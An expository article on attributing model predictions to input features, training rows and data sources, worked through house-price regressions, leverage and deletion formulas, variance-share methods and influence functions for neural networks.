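# Finding Which Input Data Influence a Model, in Simple Regressions and in Deep Neural Networks

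## What it means for input data to influence a model

A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as the price a house would fetch or the next word of a sentence. Its designers choose the general form of its rule, and a training procedure fits the details to past cases with known outcomes. The estimate therefore depends on both the facts about the current case and the past cases used in training. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much each piece of data contributed. Researchers use it to find errors in training data, check what a model relies on, put a price on data, and explain decisions to the people affected.

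House valuation is a convenient example because public bodies do it with models and publish their methods. The Cook County Assessor's Office estimates the home values on which owners in and around Chicago pay property tax. According to its *How Residential Property Is Valued*, the office bases each estimate on the home's own characteristics and on patterns in how other homes' characteristics affected their sale prices. Its online *Home Value Report* therefore shows owners both the data about their home and the five "most significant" past sales.

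### Linear regression

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features, where a feature is one variable that the model receives about a case:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the feature values, and the b's are the coefficients. Each coefficient except the constant b₀ gives the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The coefficients are usually chosen by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes in the training data.

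Take four invented sales, with prices in dollars:

| Sale | Floor area (sq ft) | Garage | Price | Fitted price | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | no | 200,000 | 195,000 | +5,000 |
| B | 1,000 | yes | 210,000 | 215,000 | −5,000 |
| C | 2,000 | no | 300,000 | 305,000 | −5,000 |
| D | 2,000 | yes | 330,000 | 325,000 | +5,000 |

The least-squares model prices a house at $85,000, plus $110 per square foot, plus $20,000 if it has a garage. R-squared, the share of the variation in prices explained by the fitted values, is about 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Such a close fit is unsurprising with four sales and three coefficients, and an owner can't tell from it how well the model would price a fifth house.

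A formula gives these coefficients in a single calculation, so everyone who fits the same four sales gets the same model. Another exact formula gives the effect of deleting a sale, using that sale's leverage (how strongly its outcome affects its own fitted value).

### Neural networks

A neural network also turns features into a prediction, but in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with many layers is called deep. The weights and constants are its parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them. Because of the nonlinear functions, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of all the others. A garage might add a lot to the estimate for a suburban house and nothing for a city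 apartment, so no single coefficient describes its effect.

There is generally no formula for the best parameters either. Training begins from randomly chosen weights, as *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) describes, and improves them in small steps. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are; the mean of the squared residuals is a common one. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step goes the opposite way:

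new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(old θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) explains the trade-off in choosing it: too large a rate can overshoot the minimum, and too small a rate makes training slow. Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would cost too much. Practitioners therefore use a small random portion of the data each time, a mini-batch, a procedure that *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) sets out for beginners.

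Work on influence often uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe it as a measure of curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes of the loss change as the parameters move. Giving one training example slightly more weight changes the loss a little and shifts its lowest point. The shift is small if the loss curves steeply around that point, but the same change in weight can move the parameters a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining, depend on this relation. The curvature is the same for all parameter values in a least-squares regression, but it varies with the parameters in a network.

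Because the starting parameters and the mini-batches are random, two training runs on identical data can end with different parameters and somewhat different predictions. If a developer trains a network once with a certain example and once without it, part of the difference may be due to chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices, among the things that can significantly alter an example's influence.

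### Four meanings of "input data"

Someone who wants to know which input data influenced a model may have any of four things in mind.

The input data that most immediately influence a prediction are the features of the case at hand, such as the floor area of the house that the model is pricing. In an image a feature may be a pixel, and in a text a token (a word or a piece of one). Feature attribution scores each feature for its contribution to one prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places feature attribution at the moment of prediction, when the model is already trained and the analysis does not change its parameters.

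A training example is one case or document from which the model learned, such as sale D. Sale D affects the prediction for a new house only through the parameters it helped to set, and training data attribution scores that effect.

People may also mean a whole data source, a group of inputs with a common origin. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a survey of how organizations can train a model jointly without handing over their records, describes two kinds of source. Two regional banks record the same features about different customers, so each contributes a block of rows. A bank and an online shop in the same city share many customers but record different facts about them, so each contributes a block of columns. Removing one of the regional banks leaves the model with fewer people to learn from, while removing the shop keeps the people but takes away their browsing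 and purchase histories, both in the training data and in every future case. Yang and colleagues note that parties who supply columns must keep cooperating when the model makes predictions, not only while it trains.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the rows for all the patients from one hospital together affect a model. The unit can also be larger or smaller. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list attribution to single tokens, individual examples, groups and entire domains of training data.

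The remaining meaning applies to language models, which are networks that assign probabilities to the next token given the text so far. A user or a search tool often places documents in the prompt, the text that the model receives with a question. Context attribution scores each passage in the prompt for its effect on the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls these passages "sources" and mostly uses single sentences, though in other uses of the word a source can be a whole hospital or supplier. A passage is more like a feature than a training example in that it comes with the case, doesn't change the parameters, and can be removed by anyone who can rerun the model. The model may also produce an answer from what it learned in training, without using the prompt's passages. Good context scores would then attribute the answer to none of them.

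### Influence as a counterfactual

In all of these cases, an input influences an output if the output would have been different with that input changed or absent, and the size of the difference measures the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces this idea to David Hume in 1748 and to David Lewis, who in 1973 built a theory of causation on the view that a cause is "something that makes a difference".

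The deletion effect of a training example is the prediction of a model trained without it, minus the prediction of the model trained on all the data. Many authors subtract in the opposite order, so the meaning of a score's sign varies between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

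The regression above values a 2,000-square-foot house with a garage at 325,000 dollars. Without the garage, the estimate would drop by 20,000 dollars to 305,000. With 1,000 square feet instead of 2,000, it would drop by 110,000 dollars to 215,000. So floor area mattered most to this estimate.

To find which past sale mattered most to the owner's estimate, one deletes each sale in turn and fits the regression again on the other three. Deleting sale D lowers the estimate by 15,000, to 310,000. Deleting A, B or C instead raises it to 330,000. Sale D therefore mattered most, and the owner could not have learned this from the answer about floor area. The same coefficients apply to a neighbor's house with 1,000 square feet and no garage, so a garage or an extra square foot would add as much to the neighbor's estimate as to the owner's. But deleting sale A moves the neighbor's estimate most. The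 Cook County Assessor's Office uses software that calculates the contribution of each feature and a set of comparable sales in separate computations.

Some features, such as a garage, can be absent from a house, but floor area can't, so its influence has to be measured against a reference case, called the baseline. The drop of 110,000 came from using a house of 1,000 square feet as the baseline. With a baseline of 1,900 square feet, floor area accounts for only 11,000, which is less than the garage, so the change of baseline reverses the ranking.

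If "absent" means "unknown", we must also choose how to fill in the missing fact. For example, half of all houses in a larger market might have a garage, compared with nine in ten houses of 2,000 square feet. Filling in the fact from the whole market credits the garage with 10,000 dollars (half of 20,000), while filling it in from houses of the same size credits it with 2,000 (a tenth of 20,000). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of scoring features relies on assumptions of this sort, and that anyone who publishes scores should state them.

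Deleting one training example can understate its influence when other examples overlap with it, even though deletion seems better defined because a row is either in the file or not. Suppose a clerk entered sale D twice. The owner's estimate is then about 327,100 dollars. Deleting one copy lowers it by roughly 2,100 dollars, and deleting both lowers it by roughly 17,100. Each copy seems to matter little on its own, although together they matter more than any other sale. Philosophers call a more extreme version of this problem overdetermination. For example, several assassins fire at once, and the victim would have died even if any one of them had not fired. The counterfactual definition works for such cases only if we specify what to remove together.

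Influence on a model is also easy to confuse with other relations. The garage coefficient describes how the estimate changes when someone changes the entry in the garage column. An owner who builds a garage may gain more or less than 20,000 dollars, because houses with garages may also differ in ways the model does not record. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing these two effects a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. With language models, people usually confuse causing a statement with supporting it. If a model misreads a passage and outputs a false statement, that passage caused the statement, though nothing in the prompt supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution to causes "contributive" and attribution to support "corroborative".

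A third relation is similarity, which the Cook County Assessor's Office uses to find comparable sales. Its model adds up the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no rules about a property that ends in a leaf holding a dollar amount. The office counts the trees in which a past sale lands in the same leaf as the home. In its worked example with ten trees, the two closest sales share six leaves with the target house. This is a sensible way to find houses that the model treats alike, but it does not involve deleting a sale and training again. A sale with many near-duplicates could score high and still have almost no deletion effect. In the headline of its announcement, *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), the office promises owners the sales with the most "impact" on their home's value, which overstates what the method shows.

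### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an influence score is correct or useful. A proof establishes what holds for every model that satisfies its assumptions, but not whether a particular network satisfies them. In a controlled experiment, researchers change the data and measure the result. They can delete examples and retrain, or add a clue whose importance they know in advance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test in which experimenters print captions on photographs and vary how often the captions are wrong. A model trained on accurate captions will probably rely on them, so a good feature score should identify the caption as important. Such experiments provide a known answer to check scores against, but only for the models and data tested. Retraining the largest language models for every question takes too much computation, so researchers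 often compute scores on an existing model and look for patterns. These observations show what the scores look like at full scale, but not whether deleting examples and retraining would confirm them. Laws and everyday practice, such as the assessor's, are evidence of what explanations people are owed or given, not of whether those explanations are accurate. Finding out whether an explanation helps anyone requires experiments with people. In one design from the same textbook, participants study a model's outputs with or without explanations, then try to predict what the model will do on new cases.

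## Features in a regression: what the coefficients tell and where they mislead

### Contributions that add up

Anyone who has the coefficients of a linear regression can split a prediction exactly into one contribution per feature. Write the fitted rule for the case at hand, write it again for a case with every feature at its mean, and subtract. The constant b₀ cancels:

f(x) − f(mean) = b₁(x₁ − mean₁) + … + bₖ(xₖ − meanₖ)

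The four invented sales average 1,500 square feet, and half of them have a garage. The model predicts a price of $260,000 for a house with these average values, counting the garage as 0.5. Its prediction for the owner's house, which has 2,000 square feet and a garage, is $65,000 higher. Floor area accounts for $55,000 of the difference (110 × 500), and the garage accounts for the remaining $10,000 (20,000 × 0.5).

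Each contribution depends only on its own feature. The garage adds $10,000 relative to the average house whether the house has 900 square feet or 5,000. This follows from the form of the model and isn't evidence about how houses are valued. A designer who suspects that garages are worth more on large houses can add the product of the two features as a column, but then the garage's contribution varies with floor area. The contributions, unlike the coefficients, also depend on the baseline, which matters when a lender has to explain a refusal.

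### Units and standardized coefficients

A coefficient's size depends on the units of its feature, so ranking features by coefficient size can mislead. In the house model, the garage has a much larger coefficient (20,000) than floor area (110). But if the assessor records area in thousands of square feet, its coefficient becomes 110,000 and the ranking reverses, although every prediction stays the same. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives a real example, a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height in which the slope is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimeter and 1,549 per mile.

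Coefficients are comparable if the features share a unit that matters to the person asking. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each weekly apple lowers yearly visits to the doctor by 1.5 and each orange by 0.25. An apple has a larger effect than an orange, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, spending a dollar a week on apples lowers yearly visits by 3, compared with 5 for oranges.

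Where no such unit exists, researchers often use standard deviations. The standardized coefficient is

βⱼ = bⱼ × (standard deviation of xⱼ) / (standard deviation of y)

and it gives the change in the prediction, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the feature rises by one of its own standard deviations. For the four sales it is 0.98 for floor area and 0.18 for the garage. This settles the problem of inches and miles, but the result now depends on how much each feature happens to vary in the data. King shows this with a regression on three rows. He adds a fourth row that lies exactly on the fitted line, far from the others. The raw coefficient stays at 0.25, while the standardized one climbs from 0.50 to about 0.98.

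Standardized coefficients can even rank slopes in the wrong order. *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, from the University of Virginia Library, simulates a feature with a true slope of 1 in one population and 2 in another. The feature's standard deviation is 9 in the first population and 4 in the second, so its standardized coefficient is larger in the first, even though its slope there is half as steep.

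Gelman accepts these objections but still recommends rescaling as a default, since people will compare the coefficients in a table anyway. He divides numeric features by two standard deviations, so that a one-unit change runs roughly from a low value to a high one, like the change from "no" to "yes" in a binary feature. In his regression of Americans' party identification, the raw coefficient for being Black (−0.98) is twice the size of the one for parents' party (0.49). Rescaling raises the coefficient for parents' party to 1.66 and leaves the other unchanged. This seems a fair use of standardized coefficients, which measure how much each feature moves the predictions across one particular population. Problems arise when someone applies the ranking to a different population.

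### Logistic regression

Many models predict a probability, for example that a borrower will default. A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so logistic regression sets it equal to the log-odds instead:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The exact split therefore holds for the log-odds but not for the probability p, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is steep around p = 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Gelman's second example is a logistic regression for rodents in New York apartments, in which each additional physical defect adds 0.49 to the log-odds. One more defect raises the probability from 50% to 62% in one apartment, but only from 10% to about 15% in another.

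When two features change together, the rise in probability we attribute to each also depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose each adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.5. The feature we count first raises the probability by 0.38, to 0.88, and the other raises it by only 0.10, to 0.98. To divide the total rise between them, we need an additional rule, such as averaging over both orders, which gives each 0.24.

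### When features are correlated

In the four sales, large houses have garages exactly as often as small ones, so the two features are uncorrelated. Real features are usually correlated, which makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Statisticians call a strong correlation between features collinearity.

Take two standardized features that correlate 0.9 with each other, and 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome. Least squares gives

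β₁ = (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.79
β₂ = (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.21

and R-squared is 0.79 × 0.6 − 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.368. The second feature has a negative coefficient even though cases with more of it tend to have higher outcomes. There is no mistake in this. If the second feature were related to the outcome only through its overlap with the first, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The actual correlation is a little lower. So among cases with the same value of the first feature, those with more of the second have slightly lower outcomes, and a coefficient describes exactly this kind of comparison.

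Such comparisons rest on little information, because cases with equal values of the first feature hardly differ in the second. In a sample of 100 cases, the standard error of β₂ would be about 0.19, nearly as large as the coefficient. If the second feature's correlation with the outcome were 0.58 instead of 0.50, the coefficients would be 0.41 and +0.21. For a case one standard deviation above the mean on both features, the prediction would rise only from 0.58 to 0.62. Collinearity thus leaves the sum of the coefficients fairly stable, but the way it divides between the features can vary widely. An explanation that lists each feature's contribution can therefore look precise and still depend on which sample the developer drew.

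Standardizing doesn't help here. When the first feature is held fixed, the second has only 0.44 of its usual standard deviation, so a change of one full standard deviation is a large step. In 1994, the statistician Johan Bring proposed scaling each feature by the standard deviation it has left when the others are held fixed. The University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* explains that coefficients scaled this way rank in exactly the same order as their t-statistics (the ratios of coefficients to their standard errors).

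Overlap also makes two ways of removing a feature give different results. In the case just described, setting the second feature to its mean raises the prediction from 0.58 to 0.79. Deleting its column and refitting the model gives 0.60, because the first feature's coefficient drops to 0.60 now that it also reflects what the two features shared.

### Dividing R-squared

Another approach is to measure how much of the model's fit each feature accounts for. When the features are uncorrelated, each one's contribution is its squared standardized coefficient, and the contributions add up to R-squared. In the house model, floor area contributes 0.960 and the garage 0.032, for an R-squared of 0.992.

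When features are correlated, the variance a feature explains depends on which others are already in the model. The first feature in the worked example explains 0.36 of the variance alone, but adds only 0.118 when it enters after the second. Cain and Watts (1968) show in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report* that this "unique" share equals the squared standardized coefficient times the fraction of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, here 0.62 × 0.19. The second feature explains 0.25 alone and adds 0.008 when it enters last. About two thirds of the explained variance is therefore common to both features and is not included in either unique share.

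Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed a way to divide all of it in a 1980 textbook. Enter the features one at a time and credit each with the rise in R-squared when it enters. In any single order the credits add up to the full R-squared. Since nothing in the data favors one order over another, repeat this for every order and average:

| Order | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.360 | 0.008 |
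| Second, then first | 0.118 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.239 | 0.129 |

For p features the share of feature j is

shareⱼ = (1/p!) × Σ over all orders of [R²(features before j, and j) − R²(features before j)]

Many orders place the same features before j, so one regression per subset is enough. Ten features have 3.6 million orders but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) says that the proposal attracted little notice at first, presumably because it required so many regressions, and that researchers in several fields later reinvented it.

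One reinvention is *Dominance Analysis* (1993), by the psychologist David Budescu, which compares features in pairs: one feature dominates another if it adds more to R-squared whichever of the remaining features are already in the model. In the example, the first feature dominates the second because 0.36 exceeds 0.25. Often neither feature adds more in every case, and ranking them then requires averaging their contributions. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) notes that these averages equal the shares of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. They are also Shapley values, which come from a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a widely used method for scoring features, applies the same averaging to the predictions of any model.

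Logistic regression has no ordinary R-squared. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a substitute based on the likelihood, which is 0 for a model without features, never falls when a feature is added, and is 1 for a perfect fit. With a measure like the raw log-likelihood, which doesn't start at 0, the shares can still rank the features but don't add up to the model's fit.

### Objections to averaging

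The most common complaint is that a feature can get a share of the variance even if the model doesn't use it. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) give an example where the outcome equals the first feature. A second feature that has a correlation of ρ with the first still gets a share of ρ²/2, which is 0.405 when ρ is 0.9. In another of their examples, a feature with a coefficient of 0.001 gets 20% of the variance because it has a correlation of 0.9 with a feature whose coefficient is 1.

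Grömping's algebra for two features shows where this credit comes from. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's correlation with the outcome also divides R-squared, giving shares of 0.474 and −0.105 in the worked example. Averaging over orders moves 0.234 from the feature with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller, which raises the second feature's share from −0.105 to 0.129.

Grömping defends this transfer when the question is about causes. Suppose parents' education affects test scores only through the school they choose and the help they give with homework. With all three features in the regression, parents' education has a coefficient of zero, but a share of zero would be odd because it influences the other two. If parents' education were instead merely a by-product of something else in the model, zero would be right. Since the regression is the same in both situations,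 she treats the transfer as a precaution against not knowing which one holds.

Grömping grants that a feature with a zero coefficient should get no share when the only goal is prediction. Barry Feldman's proportional method has this property. It gives more weight to orders that begin with the features that contribute strongly on their own. In the worked example, the order that starts with the first feature gets 93% of the weight, and the shares become 0.344 and 0.024. However, in Grömping's simulations with four features, the proportional shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample when the features were positively correlated.

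Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the averaging itself because most of the submodels are poor models that nobody would use. They also see no reason for importance to be additive, and they ask what a share of a given size means. For R-squared, Acemoglu and colleagues have an answer to that last question, since a share of 0.239 is 24% of the outcome's variance. In simulations by Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002), Budescu's method also identified the dominant feature more often than commonly used measures did, though such a test presupposes a definition of "dominant".

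Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to use the squared coefficient in a linear model, though they admit that this is debatable. Supporters and critics of averaging disagree most about identical columns. If ten columns are identical and only one has an effect, averaging gives each a tenth of the credit, and a reader may conclude that none of them matters much. Grömping finds equal shares reasonable because nothing in the data distinguishes the columns. Verdinelli and Wasserman argued in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) that the importance of one such column should be impossible to estimate, and that its confidence interval should be infinitely wide.

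The first complaint seems the most important for finding out which inputs influence a given model. The second feature's share of 0.129 measures how well it would predict in models that the developer did not choose. Raising that feature lowers the prediction in the model actually in use, which the positive share does not show.

### A source as a block of columns

A source that supplies columns, like the online shop that joins its records to a bank's, calls for the same calculation on a whole block. Fit the regression with and without the block. The rise in R-squared is the block's unique contribution, and the partial R-squared expresses it as a fraction of what the other columns left unexplained:

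partial R² = (R² with the block − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

Suppose the bank's columns alone explain 0.30 of the variance in repayment, the shop's columns alone explain 0.20, and both together explain 0.38. Adding the shop's columns to the bank's explains 0.08 of the 0.70 that the bank's columns left unexplained, so the shop's partial R-squared is 0.11. Averaged over the two orders of entry, the shop's contribution is 0.14 and the bank's is 0.24.

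Treating the block as one unit avoids dividing credit among overlapping columns from the same supplier. It is also fairer between suppliers. If the bank supplies the same column twice and the shop supplies a third copy, averaging over columns gives the bank two thirds of the credit, while averaging over sources gives each supplier half. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) points out that this problem disappears when the blocks are uncorrelated with each other, because the shares of a block's columns then add up to the block's own R-squared.

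The best-known dispute over blocks of columns concerns the Coleman Report, a 1966 federal study of American schools with data on some 600,000 students. The report grouped the school columns into facilities, curriculum, teacher qualities, teacher attitudes and the student body. *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Gamoran and Long, 2006) recounts that these five blocks together accounted for 8% of the variance in ninth graders' verbal scores. A model that also included two family factors and a measure of the student's own attitude accounted for 38%, and many readers concluded that schools hardly matter.

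A 2016 retrospective in Education Next criticizes Coleman's team for entering family background into the regression first. This order credited family background with all the variation in achievement that it and schools could both explain. If children of educated parents also have more experienced teachers, part of the teachers' effect is attributed to family background. This objection to the method is sound, but Gamoran and Long report that Hanushek and Kain tried other orders in 1972 and still found that school resources had a limited effect.

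The retrospective's other objection applies regardless of the order of the features. School years were nearly the same length everywhere, so their length could explain almost none of the differences in scores, even if adding days would help every student a great deal. Explained variance depends on how much a feature varies as well as on the size of its effect. Cain and Watts concluded that policymakers need coefficients, scaled to something like the gain per dollar, and they extended the argument to groups of features.

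### Coefficients and causes

A coefficient can guide such a decision only if it describes a cause, and the regression alone can't establish that. In the worked example, raising the first feature by one standard deviation raises the prediction by 0.79, but the effect on the outcome depends on how the correlations arose, and the same data fit three explanations. If the first feature causes the second, the second rises by 0.9 and the outcome rises by 0.79 − 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.60. If the second causes the first, the second doesn't change and the outcome rises by 0.79. If some unrecorded factor drives both features and the outcome, the effect may be zero.

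Christenfeld, Sloan and colleagues warn in *Risk Factors, Confounding, and the Illusion of Statistical Control* that adding controls, the usual remedy, fails when researchers measure the controls imperfectly or miss some of them. Suppose income is the only cause of an outcome and correlates 0.6 with it, while a neighborhood score correlates 0.8 with income but has no effect of its own. If recorded income is a noisy measure that correlates 0.8 with true income, the regression gives recorded income and the neighborhood score the same coefficient, 0.29, and more data would not separate them.

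Researchers studying schools after Coleman ran into this difficulty. By the 1990s, they had run hundreds of regressions of achievement on school resources. Gamoran and Long describe two major reviews of this work. One found moderate effects of resources such as smaller classes, and the other found no consistent effect. Schools may also receive more resources because their students do well, or because they do badly, and researchers can't tell either possibility apart from an effect of the resources by looking at a coefficient. An experiment in Tennessee avoided this problem by randomly choosing which children were placed in small classes, and it showed that smaller classes raised test scores in the early grades.

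## Training rows and data sources in a regression

A single training row can determine most of a regression coefficient. In least squares, exact formulas give the effect of deleting any row or group of rows.

### The hat matrix and leverage

Put the features of the training rows into a table X, with one line per row and a leading column of ones for the constant, and put the outcomes into a list y. The least-squares coefficients are

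b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

where X′ is X with its lines and columns exchanged and ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse. Multiplying X by b gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Xb = Hy, with H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying y by H gives the fitted values, ŷ ("y-hat"). Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes in the training data, and H contains the weights. The i-th diagonal entry of H, hᵢ, is the leverage of row i. If the outcome of row i rises by 1, the row's fitted value rises by hᵢ. H depends only on the features, so we can calculate a row's leverage before we know its outcome.

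Leverage is never below 0 or above 1, and the leverages of all rows add up to the number of coefficients. A row with a leverage of 1 forces the fit to pass exactly through it, whatever its outcome. With a single feature and n rows,

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − mean)² / Σ(xⱼ − mean)²

so the rows with high leverage are those with feature values far from the average.

### Deleting one row

Deleting row i from a regression changes the coefficients exactly as lowering its outcome by dᵢ would, where dᵢ is the row's actual outcome minus the outcome predicted by the coefficients b₍₋ᵢ₎ fitted to the other rows. If we keep the row but replace its outcome with this prediction, the row lies exactly on the fit given by b₍₋ᵢ₎ and adds nothing to the squared error, so least squares on all n rows gives b₍₋ᵢ₎ again.

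The effect of lowering an outcome is easy to work out, because the coefficients are a weighted sum of the outcomes. They change by −(X′X)⁻¹xᵢdᵢ, where xᵢ lists the features of row i, and the row's own fitted value changes by −hᵢdᵢ. That new fitted value must equal yᵢ − dᵢ. Hence the original residual eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ equals (1 − hᵢ)dᵢ, and dᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Substituting this gives the deletion formula:

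b₍₋ᵢ₎ = b − (X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the one fit to all the rows, so there is no need to refit the regression. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to papers by Beckman and Trussell in 1974 and Cook in 1977.

The four invented house sales provide a check. Their model has three coefficients and the sales are symmetric, so each has a leverage of 0.75. Sale D has a residual of $5,000, and dividing it by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 gives $20,000. Without sale D, the model should value that house at $330,000 − $20,000 = $310,000, which is what refitting gave.

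In a second example, a row with a modest residual controls the slope. The five rows have x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, and the fitted line is ŷ = 2.68 + 0.28x.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Slope without the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.24 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.52 | +0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.80 | +1.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
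| 10 | 5 | 5.48 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The row at x = 4 has the largest residual, but deleting it doesn't change the slope because its x is exactly the average. The row only raises the whole line by 0.3. The row at x = 10 has a residual less than half as large, and deleting it raises the slope from 0.28 to 1.00. The other four rows lie on the line y = x + 1, which predicts 11 at x = 10, where the actual outcome is 5. The residual there is only −0.48 because the row pulls the fitted line close to its own outcome. Dividing that residual by 1 − h = 0.08 gives −6, the gap between the actual outcome and the prediction from the other four rows. An analyst who looked for influence on the slope by scanning for large residuals would pick the row at x = 4 and miss the one at x = 10.

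### Cook's distance

The slope is only one of the things a row can affect. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a single number for the effect on all the fitted values together. Add up the squared changes in the fitted values when row i is deleted, and divide by the number of coefficients p times the residual variance s²:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ(ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎)² / (p s²) = (eᵢ² / (p s²)) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

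The second form shows that a row needs both a residual and leverage to score high. In the example, s² is 0.96, and Cook's distance is 17.25 for the row at x = 10 and 0.47 for the row at x = 1. A common rule of thumb is to examine any row above 1. Deleting the row at x = 4 doesn't change the slope, but it lowers every prediction by 0.3, so the row scores 0.23. Cook's distance is thus useful for a general inspection of the data. For the effect on one coefficient or on the valuation of one house, the deletion formula is better because it computes that change directly.

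### The first-order estimate

Most models have no exact deletion formula, and the usual substitute is a first-order estimate. Give every row a weight of 1, work out how fast the coefficients change as the weight of one row starts to fall, and assume that they keep changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0. This is an influence function, the tool that researchers also apply to neural networks. For a least-squares regression it gives

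b₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ b − (X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ

which is the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. For the row at x = 10, the estimate is a slope of 0.34, when the correct answer is 1.00. So the first-order estimate can fail badly even in a regression with one feature and five rows.

The error occurs because the slope doesn't change at a constant rate as the last row's weight is reduced. Halving the weight raises the slope only to 0.33. Cutting it to a tenth raises the slope to 0.58, and most of the change beyond 0.33 comes from removing that last tenth. The first-order estimate also gets the ranking wrong, because it assigns the rows at x = 1 and x = 10 effects of exactly the same size, 0.058 in opposite directions, while the true effects are 0.09 and 0.72.

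The missing factor hardly matters for rows with low leverage. The average leverage is p/n, so in a regression with three coefficients and 10,000 rows, most rows have almost no leverage. But in a model with about as many coefficients as rows, high leverage is normal, and the first-order estimate will understate the effects of most rows.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor for other models. For each row, they take the first-order estimate but use the curvature of the loss without that row. In a least-squares regression this gives the exact deletion effect. In logistic regression it amounts to dividing the first-order estimate by 1 − hᵢ, with the leverage now

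hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × xᵢ′A⁻¹xᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for row i and A is the Hessian of the loss. The result is no longer exact, because the curvature of a logistic loss changes when the coefficients do. It costs hardly more to compute than the first-order estimate, since both use the same matrix inverse.

To test the method, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five tasks with images, emails and sound recordings. One task, telling dogs from fish, had 1,800 training images and 2,048 features. They deleted sets of 0.1% to 5% of the rows, refitted the model and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The rescaled scores were much more accurate on every task, while the first-order scores were typically too small. In a separate test, they added a mislabeled image to the training data, and the first-order score again understated how much that image had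 changed the prediction.

These results also help explain why first-order scores often rank sets of rows correctly despite being too small. If all rows have similar leverage, omitting the factor shrinks every score by about the same proportion, which doesn't change their order. But first-order scores ranked the sets incorrectly on the task of telling cats from dogs. The rescaled scores had visible errors on the sound recordings, and the experiments covered only logistic regression.

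### Deleting a whole source

The deletion formula extends to any set of rows S, such as all the rows from one bank or hospital:

b₍₋S₎ = b − (X′X)⁻¹X_S′(I − H_S)⁻¹e_S

Here X_S and e_S hold the features and residuals of the deleted rows, H_S is the part of the hat matrix whose rows and columns both correspond to the deleted rows, and I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of H_S measure how strongly one deleted row's outcome affects another's fitted value. If they are all zero, the deleted rows don't interact, and the formula reduces to the sum of the single-row effects.

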